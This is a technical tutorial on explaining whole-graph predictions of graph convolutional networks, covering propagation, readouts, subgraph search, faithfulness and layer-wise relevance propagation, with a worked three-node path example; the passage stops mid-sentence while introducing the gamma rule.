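# Explaining how graph convolutional networks classify whole graphs: layer-wise propagation and subgraph selection

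## How a graph convolutional network classifies a whole graph

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, edges that join pairs of nodes, and a short list of numbers describing each node. Molecules fit this format well, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. A common task is to give the whole molecule one label, such as "mutagenic" (able to cause genetic mutations). The network computes a score using thousands of trained weights, but the score alone is little help to a chemist who wants to know which atoms affected it.

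Explanation methods try to identify the part of a graph that is the source of its label, such as a nitro group (one nitrogen atom with two oxygens). Many trace the score back through the network's layers, so understanding these methods requires understanding the layers first.

### The graph as two matrices

*State of the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard notation. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The node attribute matrix $X$ has one row per node, which holds that node's features. For an atom, the features usually encode the chemical element. A subgraph consists of some of the graph's nodes and some or all of the edges among them. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so a graph classifier has to give the same output for any numbering.

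The running example is a path graph with three nodes, small enough to work through by hand. One edge connects nodes 1 and 2, and another connects nodes 2 and 3. Every node has a single feature, equal to 1, so the nodes differ only in position.

### One layer

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the GCN layer for a different job, labelling single nodes such as papers in a citation network. Whole-graph classifiers use the same layer:

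$$H^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\Lambda H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds the current features, one row per node. The learned weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ multiplies each row to produce new features. Because all nodes share $W^{(l)}$, one trained network can process graphs of any size. The propagation matrix $\Lambda$ replaces the row of each node $i$ with a weighted sum of all rows, where $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the weight of row $j$ and is zero unless $j$ is $i$ or one of its neighbours. Finally, ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, a stack of layers would amount to one large matrix multiplication.

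Kipf and Welling build $\Lambda$ from the adjacency matrix in two steps. They add a self-loop to every node, an edge from the node to itself, because otherwise a node's own features would drop out of its update. Then they divide each entry by the square roots of the two nodes' degrees:

$$\tilde A = A + I, \qquad \Lambda_{ij} = \frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$, counting $i$ itself. The division keeps the numbers in check. On the three-node path the undivided matrix $\tilde A$ would turn the features (1, 1, 1) into (2, 3, 2) after one layer and (5, 7, 5) after two, and a densely connected graph would inflate them much faster.

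With self-loops, the nodes of the path have degrees 2, 3 and 2. The self-weights are therefore 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and both edges have weight $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$:

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/\sqrt6 & 0 \\ 1/\sqrt6 & 1/3 & 1/\sqrt6 \\ 0 & 1/\sqrt6 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the network has two layers, with every trained weight equal to 1 and no bias (no constant added before the ReLU). In the first layer, node 1 gets $1/2 + 1/\sqrt6 = 0.91$, node 2 gets $1/\sqrt6 + 1/3 + 1/\sqrt6 = 1.15$, and node 3 gets 0.91. The second layer applies the same mixing to the unrounded values and gives 0.92, 1.12 and 0.92. No value is negative, so ReLU changes nothing here. In a trained network, which has both positive and negative weights, ReLU sets the output of many neurons to zero.

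Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, simplify this layer to a plain mean over a node and its neighbours. This is harmless when features vary a lot, but if every node starts at 1, every mean is also 1. The three nodes would then stay at 1 through any number of layers, and the edges would have no effect on them. Xu and colleagues tested networks on 2,000 two-class graphs from Reddit in which every node had the same feature. Networks that took means over neighbours got 50.0% of the labels right, no better than guessing, while their best network that took sums got 92.4%. The $\Lambda$ of Kipf and Welling partly avoids this problem because its rows need not add up to 1 (here they add up to 0.91, 1.15 and 0.91), so the output still depends slightly on each node's degree even when all features are equal. If all nodes of a graph have the same degree, the rows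 do add up to 1 and this dependence disappears.

### From node features to one score

After the last layer, each node has its own row of features. The readout combines these rows into a single vector $h_G$ for the whole graph. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that the numbering of nodes is arbitrary, so the readout must give the same result whatever the order of the rows. Sums, means and maxima all meet this requirement, and *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (2026) lists them as the popular choices, with each feature handled separately.

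Xu and colleagues show that a sum can preserve the whole collection of node features, including repeats, whereas a mean preserves only their proportions and a maximum only the distinct values. In the running example, the sum is 2.97, the mean 0.99 and the maximum 1.12. Two copies of the path, treated as one graph, have a sum of 5.94 but the same mean and maximum. A mean readout therefore cannot distinguish a molecule with one nitro group from a molecule with two if everything else doubles as well. Xu and colleagues used the sum for molecules and proteins and the mean for social networks because those choices gave better test accuracy.

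A final classifier, often one linear layer, turns $h_G$ into a score for each class $c$:

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h_G + b_c.$$

This score is the logit. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The logit is usually easier to explain, because the probability of a class also depends on the scores of the other classes. For example, the probability of "mutagenic" can rise just because the score for "harmless" fell. The running example uses the sum readout and a final weight of 1, so its output is 2.97. If this were the single logit used to decide between two classes, the probability would be about 0.95.

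### The unfolded network and its walks

An image classifier receives its image once, at the bottom layer. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, point out that graph networks work differently. The node features enter at the bottom, but the graph itself comes in again at every layer, because every layer multiplies by $\Lambda$. For two layers, with $g$ standing for the readout and classifier together,

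$$f(\Lambda, X) = g\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\Lambda\, \mathrm{ReLU}(\Lambda X W^{(0)})\, W^{(1)}\big)\Big).$$

The computation can be drawn as an ordinary layered network whose connections follow the graph. The drawing has one copy of the nodes for the input and one for each layer, and it connects node $j$ in one copy to node $i$ in the next wherever $\Lambda_{ij}$ is not zero. The three-node path unfolds into nine node copies with fourteen connections, seven per layer. The edge between nodes 1 and 2 accounts for four of these, one in each direction in each layer. Deleting that edge therefore changes the computation in several places, and it also changes the degrees. With $\Lambda$ recomputed for the broken path, the output is exactly 3, slightly more than with the edge in place.

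A walk is a route through the unfolded network from the input to the readout. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, write it as a sequence of nodes $(m_0, m_1, \dots, m_L)$, one for the input and one for each of the $L$ layers. Information can pass along a walk only if each node after the first is either the previous node or one of its neighbours, since $\Lambda$ is zero for all other pairs of nodes. On the three-node path, (1, 2, 3) goes from one end to the other, (2, 1, 2) leaves the middle node and returns, and (1, 1, 1) uses the self-loop at node 1 twice.

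Each layer adds one step, so information travels at most $L$ edges. Node 1 affects the final features of node 3 only through the walk (1, 2, 3), and would not affect them in a one-layer network. Of the 27 possible sequences of three nodes, 17 are walks that carry information: 5 end at node 1, 7 at node 2 and 5 at node 3. These counts match the numbers that the undivided matrix $\tilde A$ produced above, because repeated multiplication by $\tilde A$ counts walks. A third layer would raise the total to 41. Xiong and colleagues stress that this exponential growth with depth makes explanations in terms of single walks computationally demanding. In a trained network, each node copy also contains many neurons, so one walk includes many routes from neuron to neuron.

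The unfolded network is an ordinary layered network, so techniques for ordinary networks also apply to it, including those that pass the output back layer by layer as relevance scores.

### Explaining one prediction

An explanation of one prediction identifies the parts of an input graph that produced a given output score from a trained network. These parts may be nodes, edges, walks or a whole subgraph. For subgraph explanations, *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) divides the input graph into a subgraph that makes the important contributions to the prediction and the remaining edges, which are irrelevant to it. A broader kind of explanation identifies patterns that drive a network towards a class in general, rather than for a particular input. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls this broader kind model-level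 and explanations of single predictions instance-level.

Four datasets recur in the experiments:

- MUTAG contains 188 molecules, with 17.9 atoms on average, and labels for their mutagenic effect on a bacterium.
- Mutagenicity is a larger collection of the same kind, with 4,337 molecules. Luo and colleagues call it "MUTAG", so the number of graphs is a safer guide than the name.
- BA-2motif is synthetic. Luo and colleagues built each graph by attaching one motif, a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle, to a random graph of the Barabási–Albert type (in which new nodes tend to link to well-connected ones), and the motif alone fixes the class. Their text gives 800 graphs and their table 1,000, the figure that *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) also gives. All nodes have identical features, as in the running example.
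- Graph-SST2 consists of about 70,000 short texts, 10.2 words each on average, with labels for positive or negative sentiment. Words are nodes, and the grammatical relations that a parser finds between them are edges. A two-layer GCN classifies 89.2% of them correctly.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue against grading an explanation method by whether it finds the explanation people expect, even though people have a good idea of what that is for most of these datasets. They separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful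 explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will take it for the model's real reasoning. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement or human-made answer keys, because anyone who could recognise the model's true reasons would not need the explanation. The test has to use the model itself, for instance by deleting the selected subgraph and measuring how much the output changes.

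Explanations of graph classifications are usually checked against a motif, and even for mutagenic molecules people disagree about which motif is correct. Luo and colleagues accept NO₂ and NH₂ groups but exclude carbon rings, because rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules. They counted it against GNNExplainer, an earlier method, when it highlighted the rings and only part of a nitro group. GNNExplainer may have been wrong, but a network may well use a ring in combination with its neighbours. Xiong and colleagues traced walks through a trained network and found that NO₂ together with the adjacent carbon ring was a strong indicator of mutagenicity. Whether the ring belongs in the explanation depends on the network and can't be determined from chemistry.

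Planted motifs can be a poor approximation to what a trained network uses, though they look safer because whoever built the dataset knows what determines the label. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* accepts them as reasonable approximations to the true explanation but notes that a trained network may not have captured the rule perfectly. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports on a synthetic dataset called STARS, where the expected explanation was a set of one to four star-shaped motifs. Tests on the stars alone showed that they could not account for what the trained networks used. A method that returned exactly the stars would have scored perfectly on plausibility but misdescribed the networks.

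Plausibility is still worth measuring once faithfulness is established, because it then provides information about the model. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, uses it to compare a trained model's decision process with human rationales. For a more recent example, Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, designed AMIGA, a graph model whose score is exactly the sum of separate contributions from each node. The contributions therefore faithfully describe the model's arithmetic. On two synthetic datasets, they also identify the planted patterns almost perfectly (0.99 and 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), which is good evidence that the model learned the intended rule. Even so, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues warn against reading the contributions as the effect of deleting a motif.

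## How explaining a graph's label differs from explaining a node's label

Kipf and Welling originally used their layer in node classifiers, which have the same layers as graph classifiers but no readout. The final classifier uses only the features of the target node, so far fewer parts of the graph can belong to the explanation.

### Where the explanation can lie

In a network with $L$ layers, only nodes within $L$ steps of the target node can pass their features to it. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, call this neighbourhood the target's computation graph and point out that it fully determines the prediction, so an explanation never has to include anything outside it. On the three-node path with two layers, the 5 walks that end at node 1 account for all of node 1's output, whereas the output for the whole graph depends on all 17 walks.

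With the $\Lambda$ of Kipf and Welling, edges outside the boundary can still slightly affect a node's output, because the weight of an edge depends on the degrees of both its ends. In a one-layer network on the path, node 3 is too far away for its features to reach node 1. Deleting the edge between nodes 2 and 3 still raises node 1's output from 0.91 to 1, because it lowers node 2's degree.

To explain a node's label, Ying and colleagues require that information can flow from the selected subgraph to the target node. An edge detached from that node can't affect its predicted label, so their explanations tend to be small connected subgraphs. *SliceGX* (2025), a later method for node labels, includes connectedness in its definition of an explanation.

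A graph's label, unlike a node's, is not tied to a particular node. The readout lets every node contribute directly to the score, so an explanation can include two groups of atoms at opposite ends of a molecule without the atoms between them. If a class is defined by the absence of a motif, there may be no subgraph to select. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations of graph labels need not be connected, and suggest keeping only the largest connected piece where users expect a single unit, such as a functional group in chemistry. This can discard real evidence, since a network may use two separate groups. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches only connected subgraphs because disconnected nodes are hard to understand. This justifies the restriction by what people find plausible,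 although nothing in the network favours connected evidence.

Explaining a graph's label is probably harder than explaining a node's label, because there is no target node to search around. *MotifExplainer* (Yu and Gao, 2022) reports how accurately several methods pick out the edges of planted motifs in two datasets, BA-2motif for graph labels and BA-Shapes for node labels. BA-Shapes is a single random graph with 80 five-node houses attached, where a node's label depends on its position in a house. GNNExplainer scored 0.925 on the node task and 0.742 on the graph task, SubgraphX 0.874 and 0.774, and PGExplainer (the method of Luo and colleagues) 0.963 and 0.926. All the nodes of a house lie within two steps of each other, so the target node in BA-Shapes roughly locates the motif. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the lower scores on the graph task are only suggestive.

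### How many candidates there are

The simplest way to find the best subgraph would be to score them all. *Graphs and unicyclic graphs with extremal number of connected induced subgraphs* (Dossou-Olory, 2018) gives formulas for the number of subgraphs, counting each connected set of nodes once, with all the edges among them.

| Graph | Connected subgraphs | With 30 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Path of $n$ nodes | $n(n+1)/2$ | 465 |
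| Cycle of $n$ nodes | $n^2-n+1$ | 871 |
| Star with $k$ leaves | $2^k+k$ | 536,870,941 |
| Complete graph of $n$ nodes | $2^n-1$ | 1,073,741,823 |

In a path, the two end nodes of a connected subgraph determine the rest of it. In a star, a connected subgraph is either a single leaf or the hub with any selection of leaves. In a complete graph, every node is a neighbour of every other, so any non-empty set of nodes forms a connected subgraph. Among connected graphs with the same number of nodes, the path has the fewest connected subgraphs and the complete graph has the most.

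Thirty nodes is a realistic size, since the molecules in Mutagenicity have 30.3 on average. At a thousand evaluations per second, scoring every candidate to explain one prediction would take half a second for the path, six days for the star and twelve days for the complete graph.

Explaining a node's label usually means searching far fewer subgraphs. In a two-layer network, a target node in the middle of the 30-node path receives information from five nodes, including itself, and only nine connected subgraphs of those nodes contain it. The number of layers limits how far information travels, but a hub can put many nodes within that range. In the star, all leaves are within two steps of each other, so a target leaf still has 268,435,457 candidate subgraphs, about half of the total.

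If the explanation of a graph's label may have several disconnected pieces, any non-empty set of nodes is a candidate, whatever the graph's shape. Even the path then has 1,073,741,823 candidates, more than two million times as many as when the subgraph must be connected. Limiting the size also reduces the number greatly. The path has 26 connected subgraphs of exactly five nodes, the star has 23,751 and the complete graph has 142,506. Scoring all of these is feasible, but setting the limit safely requires already knowing the size of the motif.

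### What a contribution means under each readout

*Application of Graph Neural Networks and graph descriptors for graph classification* (2022) remarks that the choice of readout in the literature often seems arbitrary. For explanations the choice matters, because it determines how the score divides among the nodes. With a sum readout and a linear classifier, the division is exact:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_c \cdot h_i^{(L)},$$

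where $h_i^{(L)}$ holds the final features of node $i$. Each node has its own term, just as if it were the target of a node classifier. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) uses this to extend a node-level method to graphs. The method scores the edges with each node in turn as the target, then adds up the scores. In a node task the same addition would be an error. *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that when several targets share a neighbour, its combined score mixes contributions to different predictions.

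A mean readout divides every term by the number of nodes. The split is still exact, but a node's share depends on the size of the graph. The share can also differ in sign from the effect of deleting the node. The table shows this for node 3 of the path, with $\Lambda$ recomputed after the deletion.

| Readout | Score | Share of node 3 | Score without node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.97 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
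| Mean | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Maximum | 1.12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Under the mean, node 3 contributes 0.31 to the score, yet deleting it raises the score slightly. Both results are correct because the contribution is part of the sum that makes up the existing score, while deletion compares that score with the score of a different graph.

The maximum gives all the credit to node 2, which has the largest final value. Deleting node 3 lowers the score by 0.12, because part of node 2's value came from it through the layers, but node 3 gets no credit. In a network with many features, different nodes can supply the maxima of different features. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, warn that a maximum passes relevance back to only one of its inputs, however large the others are. Their example is a person with several sick neighbours, any of whom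 could explain an infection. They propose searching for the inputs that would give a similar prediction if chosen as the maximum, and dividing the relevance among those. A smoother substitute for the maximum also spreads the credit, but in a large graph much of it can go to unimportant nodes.

Even an exact split of the readout among the nodes is a poor guide to which inputs produced it. Suppose node 1 of the path has an input feature of 1 and the other two nodes have 0. The sum readout is then 0.92, all from node 1's input. But only 0.42 of it is in node 1's final features, because the layers have moved the other 0.51 to nodes 2 and 3 (the figures are rounded). Class activation mapping (CAM) doesn't account for this movement. As *BAGEL* describes it, CAM scores each node by the weighted sum of its final features and sets negative scores to zero. It would therefore give nodes 2 and 3 more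 than half the credit, even though their input features are 0. CAM assumes that final features reflect the importance of the input, which *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* calls a heuristic assumption that may not hold.

More complicated readouts don't give an exact split. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* compares two kinds of network that have the same GCN layers but different readouts. One uses a sum, and the other uses Set2Set, which combines the nodes through a recurrent neural network. Explanations scored better for the networks that use a sum. The readout is probably the cause, since it's the only difference in design, though the two kinds of network may also have learned different rules.

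### MotifExplainer's two procedures

MotifExplainer shows what a method has to change between the two tasks. Yu and Gao reduce the number of candidates by listing motifs first. For molecules, they use established rules from chemistry to split up the graph. For other graphs, they list the rings, merge any that share more than two nodes, and add every edge outside the rings.

To explain a graph's label, they run each motif through the trained network on its own. The readout over the motif's nodes gives a vector $m_j$, and the full graph gives a vector $h$. A trainable matrix $W$ then scores how well they match, and a softmax turns the scores of all $t$ motifs into weights:

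$$s_j = m_j W h, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{t} e^{s_k}}, \qquad h' = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_j m_j.$$

The classifier receives $h'$ in place of $h$, and training adjusts $W$ until the prediction is close to the original. The explanation consists of the motifs with weights above $\sigma/t$, where the user chooses $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, these are the motifs with above-average weight.

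To explain a node's label, Yu and Gao list only motifs within $L$ steps of the target. They cannot run a motif through the network on its own, because the prediction depends on the target's final features and the target may lie outside the motif. They therefore keep the shortest path from each node of the motif to the target, and set the features of irrelevant nodes on the path to zero. The target's final features in this subgraph serve as $m_j$, and those in the full graph serve as $h$. Explaining a graph's label does not require these paths, because the readout collects the features of the motif's nodes directly.

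Nodes with zeroed features still relay information and count towards degrees, so in a node task a motif's vector partly reflects its distance from the target. In a graph task, $h'$ is an average of motif vectors, which suits the mean readout that Yu and Gao use. But under a sum readout, an average over small motifs would usually be much smaller than the sum over the whole graph.

MotifExplainer scored a perfect 1.0 on both BA-Shapes and BA-2motif. The BA-2motif score is less impressive because listing the rings in its graphs nearly finds the answer before any scoring starts. The graphs average 25 nodes and 25.48 edges. Connecting 25 nodes takes 24 edges, and a planted cycle needs one extra edge and a planted house two, which averages 25.5 if the classes are equally common. That leaves practically no rings outside the planted motifs. The Mutagenicity result is more informative. When Yu and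 Gao kept only the explanation, about 30% of the edges, the predicted probability fell by 0.031 on average, compared with 0.166 when they applied the same kind of attention layer to single edges instead of motifs.

### When all samples share one graph

Some biological studies use only one graph. In *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks*, Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues (2021) predict whether breast cancer will spread, using the same network of 6,888 interacting proteins for all 969 patients. Only the gene activity measured at each node differs between patients. Each patient gets one label, so this is a form of graph-level prediction, which Chereda and colleagues call "graph signal classification".

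All patients have the same edges, so an edge can't by itself explain why two patients get different labels. The difference has to come from the node features, though the edges affect how these combine. Each node also represents the same protein in every patient, so its relevance can be compared across patients, which is impossible for the atoms of unrelated molecules.

When nodes have fixed identities, the readout can also use separate weights for each node. Cornelis, Mathe and colleagues (2026), in *OmicsGBench*, compared such a readout with a plain mean on six datasets of this kind. On three of them, the mean lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here averaged over the classes) by 0.04 to 0.07 on average. They attribute the drop to the mean discarding information about which gene each value came from. With separate weights, a contribution belongs to a particular gene, and the same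 pattern elsewhere in the graph could contribute quite differently.

Cornelis and colleagues also found that on five of the six datasets, a model with no access to the graph came within one standard deviation of the best graph network. Known protein interactions gave no consistent advantage over edges estimated from the data. These results are a reason for caution when an explanation is a connected subnetwork, since the model may rely mostly on individual genes and the edges between them may mean little.

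The walk-based method of Schnake and colleagues seems applicable to a fixed graph, which also has walks whose relevance changes with the node features. Chereda and colleagues consider it inapplicable because it suits tasks in which each sample is a separate graph, but a better reason to avoid it is the number of walks in a network of 6,888 proteins. Deletion tests are a more serious problem. The model was trained on only one graph, so removing a protein creates an input unlike anything in its training data. Changing the protein's measured value is a milder test.

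### What carries over between the tasks

Many methods need only small changes to explain a graph's label instead of a node's. GNNExplainer uses the same optimisation for both tasks, but for a graph label its mask covers the edges of the whole graph instead of one node's computation graph. SubgraphX likewise starts its search from the whole graph when it explains a graph label. In node tasks, it also keeps the target node's features intact when it sets other nodes' features to zero. CAM and its variant Grad-CAM work only for graph labels. Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients and doesn't require a mean readout.

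Test results are harder to transfer from node labels to graph labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods using about two million explanations, all for predictions about nodes or edges. One of their measures deletes edges in order of importance and counts how often the output falls faster than under random deletion. A score of 0.5 is roughly chance. For node classification, Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output, scored 0.86 and GNNExplainer scored 0.54. But the random deletions come from the computation graph of the target, which is the node or edge whose prediction is being explained, and the corresponding measure for features treats the target separately from its neighbours. A graph's label has no such target, so the measures would need new definitions before anyone could check whether the ranking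 holds for graphs. Nerini and colleagues also left out SubgraphX and the walk-based method, which did not meet their selection criteria.

Simple baselines can also fail when the task moves from explaining node labels to explaining graph labels. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* tests networks that learn a weight for each edge. For graph labels, scoring each edge by its average weight over the layers often did worse than random scores.

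## Passing the prediction back to nodes, layer by layer

The simplest way to explain a graph's label is to score every node. Researchers already had several ways to compute such scores for the pixels of an image. In 2019, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted the main ones to GCNs in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. Most of the formulas needed little change because an image is in effect a graph with pixels as nodes.

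### Four methods from image classification

A gradient map measures how sensitive the class score $s_c$ is to a node's input features. It takes the derivative of the score with respect to each feature of node $i$, sets negative derivatives to zero and computes the length of the resulting vector:

$$\mathrm{Gradient}_i = \left\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial X_i}\right) \right\rVert.$$

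This works with any readout that has a derivative, but it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that in a linear model, the derivative with respect to an input is just its weight. The score is therefore the same whether the feature is large, small or absent.

CAM, which scores nodes by their final features, requires a mean readout straight after the last GCN layer, followed by a single linear classifier. (A sum readout would also do, since it only changes the scale.) With more layers in between, no single weight connects a feature to a class. Grad-CAM gets around this by using the average derivative over all $N$ nodes as the weight of feature $k$:

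$$\alpha_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial H_{ik}^{(l)}}, \qquad \mathrm{GradCAM}_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^{(l)} H_{ik}^{(l)}\right).$$

It works at any layer $l$ and with any differentiable readout. At the last layer of a network that meets CAM's requirements, it gives the same map as CAM up to scale.

Excitation backpropagation starts with a probability of 1 at the output neuron of the chosen class and passes it back through the network. Each neuron divides its probability among its inputs in proportion to input times weight, and inputs with negative weights get nothing. Pope and colleagues derived the rule for a mean readout, which gives each node a share proportional to its feature value. A sum readout would give the same shares. A contrastive version subtracts a second map, computed for the absence of the class.

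Pope and colleagues compared the methods on five two-class tasks, each with a three-layer GCN and a mean readout. Two tasks used scene graphs, in which the nodes are objects in a photograph and the edges are relationships between them. One was to classify scenes as country or urban (7,129 graphs), and the other as indoor or outdoor (16,261). The other three tasks were to predict whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier (2,030 molecules), blocks the enzyme β-secretase (1,512) or activates the oestrogen receptor (6,192, from the TOX21 collection).

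The table shows the range of their three measures over the five tasks. Fidelity is the fall in accuracy after hiding every node that scores above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Contrastivity is the share of highlighted nodes that are highlighted in only one of the two classes' maps. Sparsity is the share of all nodes that are highlighted in neither map.

| Method | Fidelity | Contrastivity | Sparsity |
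|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.19–0.53 | 0–1% | 0–14% |
| CAM / Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.11–0.36 | 100% | 3–9% |
| Grad-CAM, average of layers | 0.17–0.38 | 29–60% | 0–1% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.06–0.38 | 30–68% | 30–64% |
| Contrastive version | 0.04–0.35 | 73–97% | 31–76% |

The gradient map's high fidelity is less impressive than it looks. Its best score, 0.53, came from TOX21, where its sparsity and contrastivity were both 0.2%. It must have highlighted nearly every atom for both classes, so the test hid nearly the whole molecule. Grad-CAM's perfect contrastivity may also simply result from using a two-class softmax, because training tends to push the two classes' weights in opposite directions. A node with a positive sum for one class then has a negative sum for the other, and the ReLU keeps it in only one map. This would also explain why the two maps together cover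 more than 90% of the nodes.

Pope and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size and the contrastive version of excitation backpropagation for large ones. They credit Grad-CAM with the second-highest fidelity, a ranking based on the scene graphs. On TOX21 its fidelity was the lowest of all, at 0.11. They also found that amides, sulfonamides and aromatic structures were among the connected groups of atoms that Grad-CAM highlighted most often. They leave it to experiments to establish whether these groups cause the molecular properties.

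### Sensitivity against contribution

Baldassarre and Azizpour compared two gradient methods with LRP, which divides up the output instead of measuring sensitivity. Their infection task follows a known rule in which a sick person infects each neighbour who isn't immune, unless the connection is virtual. The network predicts everyone's state after one step, so this is a node-level task. In their other task, which is graph-level, the network learns from about 1,000 measured examples to predict how well a molecule dissolves in water.

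In one infection example, node 1 is sick and infects node 2. Sensitivity analysis, which uses the squared length of the gradient, gave a high score to node 2 itself, because the network would predict a worse infection if node 2 had started out sicker. This is true of the network, but it is an odd explanation for why node 2 fell ill. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, identified node 1 but gave little weight to the connection between the nodes. It also missed that another node stayed healthy because it was immune, since the gradient for immunity is negative. LRP gave positive scores to node 1's sickness and the real connection, and a negative score to node 2's initial health.

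For solubility, LRP gave positive scores to the OH groups on the outside of molecules and negative scores to non-polar aromatic rings, which matches textbook chemistry. Baldassarre and Azizpour prefer LRP because its explanations are closer to how a person would describe cause and effect. They judged plausibility from a handful of cases and give no overall score for any method. But in one hand-made example, they altered a molecule's high-scoring atoms and bonds step by step, which lowered its predicted solubility.

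They also encoded yes-or-no features as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. LRP multiplies by the input value, so a feature with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. If "healthy" were 0, the explanation could not show that a person's good health affected the prediction.

### The basic rule of LRP

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy. The relevance of the output neuron is the output score. Every neuron divides its relevance among its inputs, and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above. If every neuron passes on exactly what it received, the relevance in each layer adds up to the output score, a property called conservation.

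Conservation is a weak requirement, since giving every input an equal share would satisfy it. So would a counterexample from Bach and colleagues, in which each input's share is proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. Even inputs that counted against the prediction then appear to support it.

The basic rule keeps the signs. Suppose neuron $k$ computes $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ from its inputs $a_j$ and then applies ReLU. Each input's share is its part of that sum:

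$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} R_k.$$

ReLU needs no rule of its own. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on, and an active one outputs $z_k$ unchanged. In a GCN layer without biases, feature $a$ of node $j$ contributes $\Lambda_{ij} H_{ja} W_{ab}$ to feature $b$ of node $i$, so the rule becomes

$$R_{ja} = \sum_{i,b} \frac{\Lambda_{ij} H_{ja} W_{ab}}{\sum_{j',a'} \Lambda_{ij'} H_{j'a'} W_{a'b}} R_{ib}.$$

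Adding up $R_{ja}$ over the features of an input node gives the node's score.

On the three-node path, the output is 2.97. The sum readout passes each node its own final value: 0.92, 1.12 and 0.92. Node 1's final value consists of 0.45 from its own first-layer value and 0.47 from node 2's. Node 2's final value consists of 0.37 from each neighbour and 0.38 from itself. Adding the parts that come from each node gives that node's relevance in the first layer, and repeating the step gives the input scores.

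| Relevance of | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final features | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| First-layer features | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| Input features | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.92 |

Each row adds up to 2.97 before rounding. Node 2 has the most relevance in the middle row because it receives from both neighbours and passes on to both.

The top and bottom rows agree only because $\Lambda$ is symmetric and all the inputs are equal. In the earlier case where only node 1 has a non-zero input, LRP, unlike CAM, assigns the whole output to node 1.

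### Negative weights

The basic rule can assign very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Take a neuron with two inputs, both equal to 1, and weights of 1 and −0.9. Its value is 0.1, and the output multiplies this by 10 to give 1. The basic rule divides the relevance of 1 by 0.1 and multiplies the result by each input's contribution, so the inputs get 10 and −9. These add up to 1, as conservation requires, but each is about ten times the size of the prediction. If the second weight were −0.99 and the output were again scaled to 1, the inputs would get 100 and −99.

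Bach and colleagues note that the scores have no upper limit as $z_k$ approaches zero. Their ε rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as $z_k$, to the denominator. This bounds the scores but loses some relevance at every neuron, and a very large $\varepsilon$ would absorb all of it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which would barely change the example.

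The γ rule instead gives extra weight to positive contributions. It replaces each weight $w$ by $w + \gamma w^+$, where $w^+$ is $w$ if positive and zero otherwise, in both the numerator and the denominator:

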